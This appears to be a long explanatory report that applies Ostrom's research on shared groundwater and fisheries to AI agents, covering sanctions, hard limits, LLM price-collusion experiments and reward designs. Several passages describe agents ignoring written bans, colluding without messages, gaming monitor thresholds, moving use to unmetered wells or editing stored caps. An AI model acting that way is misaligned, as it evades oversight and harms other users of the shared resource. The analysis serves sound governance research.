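By 1990 the three agreements had been in force for a combined 107 years, with hardly any violations. Every year the watermaster tells each party how much all the others have pumped. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied. In 1985 monitoring cost $3.00 per acre-foot of water rights in the Raymond Basin and $2.40 in West Basin, about 2 percent of the cost of pumping the water.

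### Do failed systems lack these features?

Ostrom derived her principles from successes, and a feature common to all successes might be just as common among failures. Her book does examine some failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka and other groundwater basins in California. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, made a broader comparison using 91 later studies. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded whether each had succeeded and which principles it satisfied. They split three of the principles in two. Each row of the table includes only cases whose author reported a clear outcome and enough information about that row's principle.

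| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear physical boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Limits that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
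| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts users' right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes than among the failures. The two groups differed most in who the monitors answered to, though more than a third of the failures had monitors of some kind. They differed least in acceptance by the government and in having several layers of organization, since about two thirds of the failures had these too.

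These counts make the evidence for the principles look stronger than it is. Researchers who know Ostrom's list may look harder for her principles in a community that is doing well. The reviewers also worked at her university and thanked her for comments on the paper, although they took precautions against bias, such as following each author's judgement over their own.

The condition of a resource can also affect which rules people adopt. One study in the review found that, among 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya, those with guards were in worse condition. The study concluded that villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. Rules and healthy forests may also share a cause, since a community that gets on well may find it easier both to agree on rules and to protect its forest.

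### What talking and punishment achieve

Laboratory experiments can change one rule at a time. In a typical experiment, each participant divides tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that pays less per token as the group puts more in. Suppose a token earns 5 in the private investment, while *X* tokens in the shared investment earn 23*X* − *X*²/4 in total. A group of eight earns the most by putting 36 tokens in the shared investment, which yields 324 more than investing them privately. If each person instead maximizes their own earnings given the others' choices, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group's gain falls to 128, about 40 percent of the maximum.

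Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested three changes to a game of this kind. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could punish one another, and some could talk once and then punish. Talking made a large difference, although standard game theory predicts that it should make none when nobody outside the group enforces promises, as was the case here. Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that isolated and anonymous participants take too much, and that letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings. In her experiments, students who discussed their plans first more than doubled their returns.

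The evidence on punishment is less consistent. Janssen, Lee and Tyson write that researchers have found significant effects of both talking and costly punishment in various laboratory settings. But Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting participants punish one another didn't increase cooperation, whether or not they could also talk, and that talking worked much better.

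This seems to conflict with the field evidence, in which monitoring and penalties matter a lot. Time may explain the difference. Participants in an experiment keep a promise for an hour or so and see the group's results after every round, while an irrigation community has to keep its promises through droughts and across generations. In the long-lasting cases Ostrom studied, users knew one another and valued their reputations, yet they still put resources into monitoring.

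Development researchers have used groundwater games in Indian villages. Meinzen-Dick and Bruns, in *Knowledge, motivation, and agency for groundwater governance*, argue that playing such a game and then discussing it can change how people think about pumping. They recommend this partly because permits, meters and quotas often fail, and because relying too heavily on financial incentives can weaken people's own reasons to conserve. A game can also show players within hours a decline in groundwater that would take years to happen. However, they give no figures on how much villagers pumped afterwards, and the games don't change outside incentives such as free electricity in Punjab.

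### Large groups, hidden water and powerful users

Most of Ostrom's principles come from small groups whose members could watch one another. Cox and colleagues find it plausible that several of them also apply at larger scales, but their data can't settle the question. West Basin had 500 parties, but 19 producers pumped about 85 percent of the water, which makes it weaker evidence that the principles work in large groups. Southwest Kansas is closer to the difficult case because it has hundreds of farmers and no small group of them dominates.

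Groundwater use is also harder to monitor than canal use. A farmer who takes too long a turn at a canal can expect a complaint the same day. Suppose the four farms in the earlier example agree to pump 5 units each, and will each go back to maximizing each year's profit if they catch anyone cheating. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a farm that secretly pumps whatever suits it (9 units at first) gains only if the others take more than about eight years to notice. If pumping isn't metered, the neighbours might easily mistake eight years of cheating for drought.

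Edwards and Guilfoos compared ten groundwater basins on six continents. In many of the basins with falling water levels, pumping remains effectively unrestricted because coordinating so many users is costly. But Edwards and Guilfoos think managing small clusters of wells can work even where nobody manages the whole basin.

Local control can also favour the heaviest users. Some critics of the principles warn that powerful people may run a local body while everyone else participates only formally. In West Basin, signatures counted in proportion to water rights, so the 19 largest producers could nearly reach, or even pass, the 80 percent threshold without anyone else. The negotiators also based shares on pumping in 1949 instead of 1944, the year before the lawsuit. This raised the estimated total from 44,387 to 63,728 acre-feet and rewarded producers who had increased their pumping after 1944.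 The California Water Service Company, which had helped start the lawsuit and then held its pumping steady, ended up with a smaller share of the total.

The Los Angeles agreements also involved the state. Public agencies surveyed the basins, a judge threatened to impose a division if the parties couldn't agree, and the state paid a third of the watermaster's costs in the Raymond Basin. Ostrom replies, rightly, that the pumpers used public institutions to bind themselves and that officials didn't design the solution. The lawsuit meant that a judge would decide if the pumpers failed to agree, whereas before it they would all have gone on pumping. The 2023 law in Kansas had a similar effect, with the chief engineer deciding instead of a judge.

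### Which principles depend on how people feel about one another?

Several principles need only measurement and enforcement. A list of who may pump, a limit for each well, an accurate meter and a court that excludes newcomers would restrain a pumper who cared only about money. The city of Hawthorne came close to being one. It refused to sign the West Basin agreement because it believed the agreement favoured industry over the public, and by 1960 it was pumping more than 2,250 acre-feet a year above its allotment. It fought the final judgment through the courts, lost, and then cut its pumping to the limit.

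Other users limited what they took without being forced to. The California Water Service Company also refused to sign the agreement, because the base year had changed, but it kept to the amount the agreement would have given it. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka, nearly everyone broke the forest rules during the depression of the 1930s, and nearly everyone knew it. The villagers still tried to take only what they desperately needed, and witnesses said nothing because they sympathized and expected the trouble to pass. The forest survived because people shared an understanding of what the rules were for.

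Such restraint has limits even among people who know one another well. During a severe drought in another Japanese village, Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes and steal water was so strong that villagers no longer trusted even their guards. All the men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended.

Graduated penalties depend on both feelings and enforcement. A small fine can deter a villager because it comes with embarrassment and a damaged reputation. Without those, the fine has to outweigh the profit from cheating. In the four-farm example, a farmer who considers only this year's profit gains 8 by pumping 9 units instead of 5. A fine slightly above 8 would stop him if inspectors caught every violation, but if they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 80, about two and a half years' profit. A small fine will therefore not deter a farmer who cares only about profit,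 or software that pumps for him, unless meters make getting caught almost certain.

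## Do outside rules restrain AI agents?

A farmer ordered to pump less can read the order, work out the fine he would face and worry about what his neighbours will think, but the software that runs his pump may do none of this. Whether the order restrains the software depends on how it is built into the program: as text the agent reads, as part of the reward it maximizes, or as a limit on the actions it can take.

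### An instruction, a sanction and a hard limit

Suppose the water is 20 metres down and one of the four farms uses an agent that maximizes this year's profit. The agent pumps 9 units, but the authorities want it to pump 5.

An instruction to pump no more than 5 units does not change the agent's best policy if the reward stays the same. Pumping 9 units still earns 40.5 and pumping 5 earns 32.5, so training will teach the agent to ignore the instruction. An LLM agent is harder to predict because its goal, like the instruction, is text. If the prompt asks for the highest possible profit and also forbids pumping more than 5 units, the outcome depends on how the model reconciles the two.

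A sanction makes the violation costly. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which it deters even a purely selfish agent:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss when it does, and Δπ is the extra profit from the violation, which is 8 for this farm. A fine equal to the farm's profit for the year would be enough if inspectors caught at least 20 percent of violations. All of this assumes that the agent's reward includes the fine.

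A hard limit makes a violation impossible. If a valve shuts or the utility cuts the power after the fifth unit of water, the agent can't pump a sixth, however its reward is designed. Researchers who study rules for software agents call this "regimentation", as distinct from "enforcement", which leaves violations possible but penalizes them.

Under an outside limit, the agent would still earn more reward by taking more water, so it may exploit anything the limit doesn't cover, such as a second well. The agent must also be unable to change the limit, because a cap stored in a settings file it can edit is only an instruction. And the limit has to be low enough to protect the resource. The agents that shared an energy reserve had a hard limit, since none could request more than its own unmet demand, but they emptied the reserve without ever exceeding that limit.

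### A written ban and public fines

The clearest comparison of an instruction with a sanction comes from a study of price collusion rather than of a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, several of whom also ran the energy experiment, put language models in charge of two firms that sell the same two products. In each round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market, each leaving one product mostly to the other.

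These firms do harm by cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, whereas the harm in a commons comes from users failing to cooperate. The study is still relevant because it tests what makes a profit-seeking agent give up a profitable practice.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. The first arrangement had no rules. The second added a fixed ban on collusion to the prompt. In the third, a program examined the firms' published output and gave offenders a warning, then fines, then a suspension. The fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms that resumed competing could earn credits that lowered their fines.

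| | No rules | Written ban | Public sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had very little effect on collusion on average, and its effect depended on the model. On a scale from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe), the average collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings.

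The threat of sanctions alone wasn't enough to stop the agents from colluding. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents apparently had to lose money before they changed their behavior, and some kept colluding anyway. Automated pumps may likewise not comply as soon as a water agency publishes a schedule of fines.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Under sanctions, each firm also received a notice every round describing its status and how to recover, so some of the improvement may come from better feedback. The researchers also scored the results by how concentrated and specialized production was, two measures the program itself used to detect collusion, so a firm that had only learned to stay under the program's thresholds would appear to have stopped colluding. The fall in profits suggests a real change in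 behavior, although fines may account for part of the fall.

### Agreements that someone enforces

Unlike the firms, the agents in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could propose and vote on some of the rules they faced. The researchers tested six models in games for two or three players, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. They prompted each model to maximize its own points.

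Without any special arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, and players got on average 7 percent of the gain that full cooperation would have brought. They got 80 percent when they could agree on contracts that attached payments to particular actions and were enforced by the game. They got 70 percent with a mediator, a program that announces in advance what it will do and plays for anyone who hands over their move. Repeating the game with the same partner gave them 59 percent. Showing them the past conduct of new partners gave them only 23 to 32 percent, depending on how much of the history they saw.

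The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain agents without making them generous, because enforcement made restraint benefit the agents themselves. But each game had only a few possible actions, a perfect record of them, and no resource that could run out.

The same arrangements can work quite differently in a larger group. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 barter goods for 200 rounds, and added programmed cheaters until they made up nearly half the market. The table shows how much the average honest trader gained.

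| Arrangement | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Mediator for any trade | 1,556 |
| Warnings, fines and suspension by an outside program | 1,288 |
| Conversation only | 1,209 |
| Enforceable contracts | 1,130 |
| Paying to punish another trader | 685 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. Contracts did best in CoopEval, but here they did no better than conversation, partly because traders refused many of them and broke 21 percent of those that came due.

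Punishment by other traders did worst. A trader could spend 1 point to take 3 from someone else, and Ng and Shen conclude that each trader left the punishing to others, but that can't fully explain the result. If nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as with conversation alone. Yet in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had joined, traders gained 189 with punishment available and 318 without it. Honest traders may have punished one another, or the difference may have been chance. Ng and Shen also cite an earlier experiment with optional punishment, in which older language models contributed 69 to 94 percent to a common fund and reasoning models only 27 to 63 percent. On this evidence, leaving enforcement to the agents looks risky.

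A mediator is in effect a hard limit that traders choose to accept, because once both have handed over a trade, neither can cheat. A trader can also refuse to deal with anyone who won't use the mediator. Farms over an aquifer can't shut out a neighbour in this way. If he keeps control of his own pump, he draws on the same water even when every other farm has handed its pumps to a common operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents set up to respect a shared resource quickly lose out to others that take more. A limit on pumping therefore has to cover everyone over the aquifer, including those who never agreed to it.

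### Agents that write their own laws

Of these experiments, Rehm's fishery comes closest to testing binding rules on a commons. In the runs described earlier, agents could only talk, but in others they could also write laws as short computer programs. The simulation tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery and put it to a vote. Any law that won a majority took effect in every later round. Laws could cap catches, set penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. By default, the simulation confiscated everything an agent caught above its cap, so a cap worked as a hard limit with perfect, free enforcement.

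When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35, groups with laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs (75.0 percent), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5 percent) for groups without laws. The gain is uncertain because, after a correction for the study's six comparisons, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 21 percent of the time.

The effect of laws also varied widely between models, helping five of the eight. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups overfished every round and failed in all five runs without laws, but succeeded in four of five with them. Mistral Small 4's successes fell from three to one with laws.

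The advantage of having laws nearly disappeared when fish were scarce. In the middle case, where early savings could just cover the later shortage, 5 percent of groups succeeded with or without laws. In the harshest case, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, and 2.5 percent of groups succeeded with laws and none succeeded without them.

In the harshest case, a full lake could still feed four agents, at seven units each, if the group removed one agent early enough. (Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has removed someone.) Agents often proposed laws to remove agents and then voted them down. Across all three cases, laws whose preview named the agents to be removed passed 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for caps on catches. Many of these proposals would have removed more agents than seemed necessary. In the harshest case, 91 of 118 would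 have removed at least two at once.

Rehm then showed the same law to voters in different forms. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named an agent who would leave immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Two thirds of those who read a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so the voters hadn't simply missed the danger. Kansas legislators did something similar in 2023, when they set a deadline for plans without deciding whose water the plans would cut.

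In the harshest case, asking for extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning removed members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15 percent, which could be chance. The treasury's success is not very surprising, since 100 units would feed the whole group for almost three rounds. Still, a fund to compensate farmers who give up water might improve a plan's chances more than changing who votes on it.

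### A norm in place of a reward

Rehm's agents knew how the fish reproduced and how much they themselves needed to survive. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues left their agents to work out most of this from experience. The agents received no explicit reward function or table of payoffs. Each round they chose how hard to fish, saw how a few others had done, and could accept a loss to punish another agent. They also proposed and voted on a group norm in ordinary language and judged for themselves who had broken it. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved or after 50 rounds.

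Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others lasted about 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn lasted about 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Voting alone did little for GPT-4o's groups, which lasted about 17 rounds, but groups of the other two models in this test, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged 32.

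So a written norm apparently restrained some of these agents, although a written ban had hardly restrained the firms. One difference is that the agents chose the norm. They were also less bound to a competing goal. Some began with a belief such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", but they could revise it as they went along, while the firms had to pursue profit throughout. An irrigation agent with a fixed reward for yield or profit is in the same position as the firms.

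Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through some runs, and cooperation then declined faster, but the agents in that test were simple programs that followed fixed rules. The researchers never switched it off for the language models, so the results don't show whether punishment restrained those models.

Agents can sometimes coordinate using only a shared signal, without an outside rule. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021), published before language-model agents were common, describes a simulated fishery with up to 64 agents, where each could observe only its own past actions and rewards. When all the agents were also shown the same repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, they learned to use it to take turns, much as farmers do along a canal. Nobody enforced the turns or changed the rewards, yet the agents' combined welfare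 rose by 258 percent on average.

Those agents were maximizing long-term rewards, so each benefited from a healthy stock. They mainly lacked a way to coordinate. An irrigation controller whose reward stops at harvest gains nothing from water left for later years, and a shared calendar won't change that. Taking turns could still help, because neighbouring wells can run dry when they all pump at once.

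### The case for designing institutions

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that safety researchers should test groups of agents together with the rules that govern them, because agents that each behave well alone can still do harm as a group. The paper calls the tools and finite resources that agents share "artificial commons" and predicts familiar failures such as free-riding and overuse. It focuses on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it doesn't recommend more punishment. Punishment can set off further punishment, so agents also need to understand why a sanction applies and have a way to regain good standing.

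*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical companion to the market study, makes the stronger claim that neither training nor prompts can guarantee good conduct once an agent's internal goals diverge from its developer's intentions. It proposes changing what agents gain and lose while they operate, so that compliance becomes the most profitable choice.

The argument about the aquifer doesn't depend on that claim. The agents on the four farms have no hidden goals, and they empty the aquifer by doing what their owners asked.

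### Does a fine matter to software?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that fines or imprisonment would deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom. To deter an agent, a penalty has to count in the reward it maximizes. An agent rewarded only for yield would pump 10 units on each of the four farms no matter how large the fine, because its reward doesn't include money.

The fine still reaches the owner, who can give the agent a new reward or a lower cap, or go back to the old controller. This indirect route may be enough for a farm, where somebody reads the bills. Kolt also cites an argument that companies that make AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage. If one company's controllers keep breaking limits across a valley, sanctioning it could change how thousands of pumps run at once.

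Kolt warns that designing agents to care about their own money would create conflicts of interest with the people the agents work for. A farm agent doesn't need its own money, because its designer can subtract any fine from the farm's profit when calculating the reward. Similarly, the firms in the market study pursued profit, and fines were deducted from it. CoopEval's contracts changed the points that players were trying to maximize. Together these studies are fairly good evidence that language-model agents respond to penalties that reduce the quantity they are pursuing, but they provide no evidence about agents pursuing something else. An agent whose goal is uninterrupted electricity might respond more to losing access to the reserve than to a fine.

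A penalty's effect also depends on when it is introduced. A controller that finished training before installation would not respond to a new fine until somebody retrained it, whereas an LLM agent can read about the fine the same day.

### Meters, shared owners and the right number

Every successful sanction in these experiments depended on accurate records, and an agent that could be sanctioned has a reason to distort them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. A pumping agent could do this without tampering, for example by moving water use to times or wells that the meters don't cover.

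Software is easier to monitor than people in one way because, as Kolt notes, designers can make it keep detailed records of everything it does. Someone still has to check those records, and AI agents used as monitors have the same weaknesses they are supposed to catch.

Ng and Shen's later tests suggest relying on records that can be checked. They replaced the programmed cheats with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market. Honest traders could check factual claims against a public record of trades, so ordinary lies did little damage. The most effective attack cited real trades but added uncheckable claims about the other trader's motives. Combined with many bogus offers, it reduced honest traders' gains by 13 percent, but the market kept working.

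For groundwater, this favours rules based on published meter readings over rules that require judging anyone's intentions. A regulator can also compare total metered pumping with the change in water levels at monitoring wells. A large mismatch suggests that somebody is under-reporting, though it doesn't show who. Uncertainty about recharge could also hide a little cheating.

One owner may also run several agents. If each agent has its own limit, the owner can get more water by adding agents, and if each agent has a vote, an owner with three of the five can write the law. Kolt points out that agents can also create subagents, which may collude. None of these experiments gave several agents a single owner, so the evidence is indirect. The two firms in the market study divided the market without exchanging messages, and pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.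 Controllers might therefore act together even if they are forbidden to communicate or neighbours are required to buy them from different companies. Tying the limit to land, as Sheridan 6 does with its allocation per acre, removes the gain from adding agents, because a new agent brings no new land.

Even a perfectly enforced rule can set the wrong limit. Most of the groundwater cases showed that limits that are too loose let the stock run down, but some agents in these experiments did badly because they took too little. In the abundant version of Rehm's fishery, groups of Mistral Large 3 agents without laws never took more than the lake could replace. Their fishery lasted in all five runs, but at least one agent starved in each run. Some of Gupta and colleagues' groups also fished too little and starved where fish grew back quickly, usually when they had begun with altruistic beliefs.

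Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a workable set of fines by trying several in the simulated market. They tested the best set on another family of models and fixed their choice before the main runs. A water agency can't repeat trials on a real aquifer, but it can test a limit on a computer model, then revise it every few years as measurements of the real water level reveal errors. It should base those revisions on the water level, because basing them on each farm's past pumping would reward heavy use, as in Kansas.

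## Does rewarding an agent for everyone's welfare solve the problem?

An outside limit leaves the agent's reward unchanged, so the agent would still score higher if it could take more water. A multi-stakeholder reward is meant to remove that conflict by counting other people's gains and losses in the agent's score. Either each user keeps a separate agent whose reward depends partly on how the neighbours fare, or all the users let a single allocator manage the resource and reward it for the group's result.

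### Agents that count their neighbours' rewards

The simplest version adds the other users' rewards to the agent's own:

agent's reward = own reward + w × (sum of the others' rewards)

With a weight *w* of 0, the agent is selfish, and with a weight of 1 it maximizes the group's total. A higher weight leaves more water in the aquifer, as long as the agent is patient enough to count later years.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried a similar weighting on a robot that shared nine batteries with a simulated human. The first battery was worth 1.0 to whoever took it, the second 0.9, and so on. A selfish robot hoarded batteries. The split was most equal when the robot gave the human's interests the same weight as its own. The robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human when it gave the human's interests three times as much weight as its own.

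The robot had no access to the human's reward, so it estimated that reward by imagining that the two had swapped places. This works only if both value the same things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that benefits from plugging itself into a wall socket, when a cat would not. A farm agent might guess a neighbouring farm's profit fairly well this way, but it would learn nothing about what a wetland needs.

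### Penalties for inequality

Another approach penalizes gaps between users. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to describe human fairness:

agent's reward = own reward − α × (average lead of the others over it) − β × (average lead it has over the others)

Anyone who isn't ahead counts as zero in the average. The two penalties roughly model envy and guilt. The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With those values, an agent with 8 points scores −2 when four others have 10 each, and an agent with 10 points scores 9.9 when four others have 8 each.

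Hughes and colleagues tested this on five agents in Harvest, a version of the earlier apple game in which agents could fine one another. A fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the sender. Guilt helped the group only slightly. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined those that overharvested. But the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

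When the researchers delayed the envy penalty, its benefit disappeared. They think the penalty works as an early warning, because a gap between agents' harvests shows up immediately, while damage to the resource appears only later.

Groundwater users would benefit from an early warning, but penalties for unequal use provide one only when users take different amounts. If four identical farms each pump 9 units, no farm is ahead of the others, so every penalty is zero even as the water table falls.

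Earnings gaps can also appear when nobody has misbehaved. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under the envy and guilt penalties, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under another reward that favours equal earnings, the low earners used their beams to knock high earners out of the game, which narrowed the gap. An agent managing a farm on poor soil might likewise score better by harming a neighbour on good soil than by saving water.

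Demir and colleagues' main remedy was to score each agent's earnings against its own best and worst results so far, and compare those scores between agents. They also let agents estimate the others' scores from the agents they could see, since real users seldom know everyone's earnings. Returns rose and the targeted attacks stopped.

A reward can also combine the two approaches. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave agents a reward that rose with the others' rewards and with equality. In Harvest and one other game, these agents collected more in total, and shared it more equally, than selfish agents or agents with only the envy and guilt penalties.

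### Rewarding each agent's contribution

Giving every agent the group's total reward makes learning hard, since an agent's reward can rise because of something another agent did. This problem gets worse as the group grows. Some agents learn to do little while others work, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem.

The difference reward, which *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 1999, is meant to fix this:

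difference reward = group's reward − group's reward if this agent had not acted

The agent can't affect the second term, so anything that raises its difference reward raises the group's reward by the same amount.

In the laboratory game described earlier, the eight players gain most as a group when they put 36 tokens in the shared investment, or 4.5 each. Suppose that seven of them do so. The shared investment then holds 31.5 tokens, and adding *x* more changes the group's total gain by

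2.25x − x²/4

The difference reward is largest at *x* = 4.5, so an agent that receives it puts in its share of the best total. An agent that counts only its own gain would put in 20.25.

Someone has to define what "had not acted" means. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces the agent's action with a default one and warns that choosing the default can be a problem. Choosing a baseline for an impact penalty is a similar problem. Someone also has to calculate what the group would have earned without the agent. In a game this takes one more simulation, but on farmland it takes a good model of the aquifer and of every farm's profits.

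Researchers now use the same idea to train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with and without one agent, keeping the others fixed, and rewards that agent for the difference, which discourages free-riding. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present. Because these teams work on a joint task, the results don't show how agents would behave if each had an owner with separate interests.

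### One allocator for the whole group

The best evidence for the second design comes from an experiment with people, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). Groups of four played an online game with a pool of 200 units. In each round, an allocator gave each player a share of the pool. The player kept some of it as earnings and returned the rest, which then grew by 40 percent. The pool could never exceed 200, and if it reached zero it stayed empty. Games lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know that.

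To keep the pool full, the players have to return about 71 percent of what they get. If the allocator hands out all 200 units, they can keep a total of 57 each round. But each player earns more in the current round by keeping everything.

Three fixed rules served as comparisons. The equal rule gave everyone a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what each player had returned in the previous round. The mixed rule was halfway between the two.

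The learned allocator took three steps to build:

1. Several hundred groups played under rules of this kind.
2. Neural networks learned to imitate those players.
3. The allocator practised on the imitations by reinforcement learning, and its reward was the total amount that all players kept.

Koster and colleagues then tested it on new people, with 40 groups under each rule. The table includes the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

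| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Share of those games with all four players still in | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | all | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | all | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Under the equal rule, players who returned nothing still got their quarter, and the pool soon ran out. Inequality was low because everyone earned little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once never received anything again, and often only one player was left. The pool lasted about as often under the learned allocator as under the proportional rule, but players earned about 150 percent more in total under the learned allocator.

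The allocator gave most to the players who had returned most when the pool was low, and divided the units more equally when the pool was nearly full. It cut off players who kept everything, usually for one to five rounds, and then let them back in with a generous share. This resembles the mild first penalties in the long-lasting communities Ostrom studied. Nobody had programmed the allocator to readmit players or reduce inequality, but both raised total earnings because a player with nothing can't return anything.

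Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that copies the learned allocator's main pattern. It divides a fraction (pool/200)²² of the units equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. It splits about 10 percent equally when the pool holds 180 units and about 57 percent when it holds 195. In a second experiment, this rule produced about the same total earnings as the learned allocator, with less inequality. Players later earned slightly more under a retrained allocator than under the simple rule, again with more inequality.

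Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand than the learned allocator, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison was a little unfair to the allocator, because players read an explanation of how the simple rule worked but were told only the allocator's goal. Still, a water agency that had to defend its decisions in court would probably prefer a rule it could explain.

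This is good evidence that an allocator rewarded for the group's total can keep real people cooperating, but players in the game could take only what the allocator gave them. Farmers can start their own pumps, so an allocator for an aquifer would need control of every well, or quotas that somebody enforces. The reward would then affect how the allocator divides the water, but it would take an outside rule to make farmers keep to that division.

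The training method would also be harder to repeat with aquifers, because it needed hundreds of complete games and nobody has records covering the full period of use for hundreds of aquifers.

### Pools that overlap

Real users often share water with different sets of neighbours. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated a network of 50 players. Each player was at the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours. Players contributed either to all the pools they belonged to or to none. They tended to copy neighbours who earned more, and a player with too few resources couldn't contribute.

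Equal division again led to collapse, with almost nobody contributing. Proportional division kept about half the players contributing but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned allocator, rewarded for the players' average resources, got nearly everyone to contribute. In networks with a few highly connected players, the Gini coefficient was about 0.3.

That success was fragile. When the allocator had no simpler rules to imitate early in training, about 5 percent of players ended up contributing. It succeeded in seven of eight training runs when it could imitate such rules, including the one from the four-player game. When Oin and colleagues tried it on new networks for 20,000 rounds, a hundred times as many as in training, contributions fell and inequality rose in two of the four types of network.

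A simplified version held up better in all four types. It divides each pool according to its members' wealth and the central player's number of neighbours. Players on the edge of the network sometimes keep more of their own pool, which protects them from becoming too poor to contribute. When resources are plentiful, it divides the pools around highly connected players more equally. A similar method might suit wells whose effects overlap, but the simulated players follow one fixed rule for copying their neighbours, and the researchers haven't yet tested the allocator on people.

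### Sum, product or minimum?

Both allocators maximized a total or an average, which was reasonable because each unit was worth the same to everyone. But farms differ in how much they earn from a unit of water. Suppose three farms share 36 units, and each unit earns 6 on the first farm, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. The table shows the best division under three different rewards.

| The allocator maximizes | Water for each farm | Earnings of each farm | Total |
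|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of earnings | 36, 0, 0 | 216, 0, 0 | 216 |
| The product of earnings | 12, 12, 12 | 72, 36, 12 | 120 |
| The smallest earnings | 4, 8, 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |

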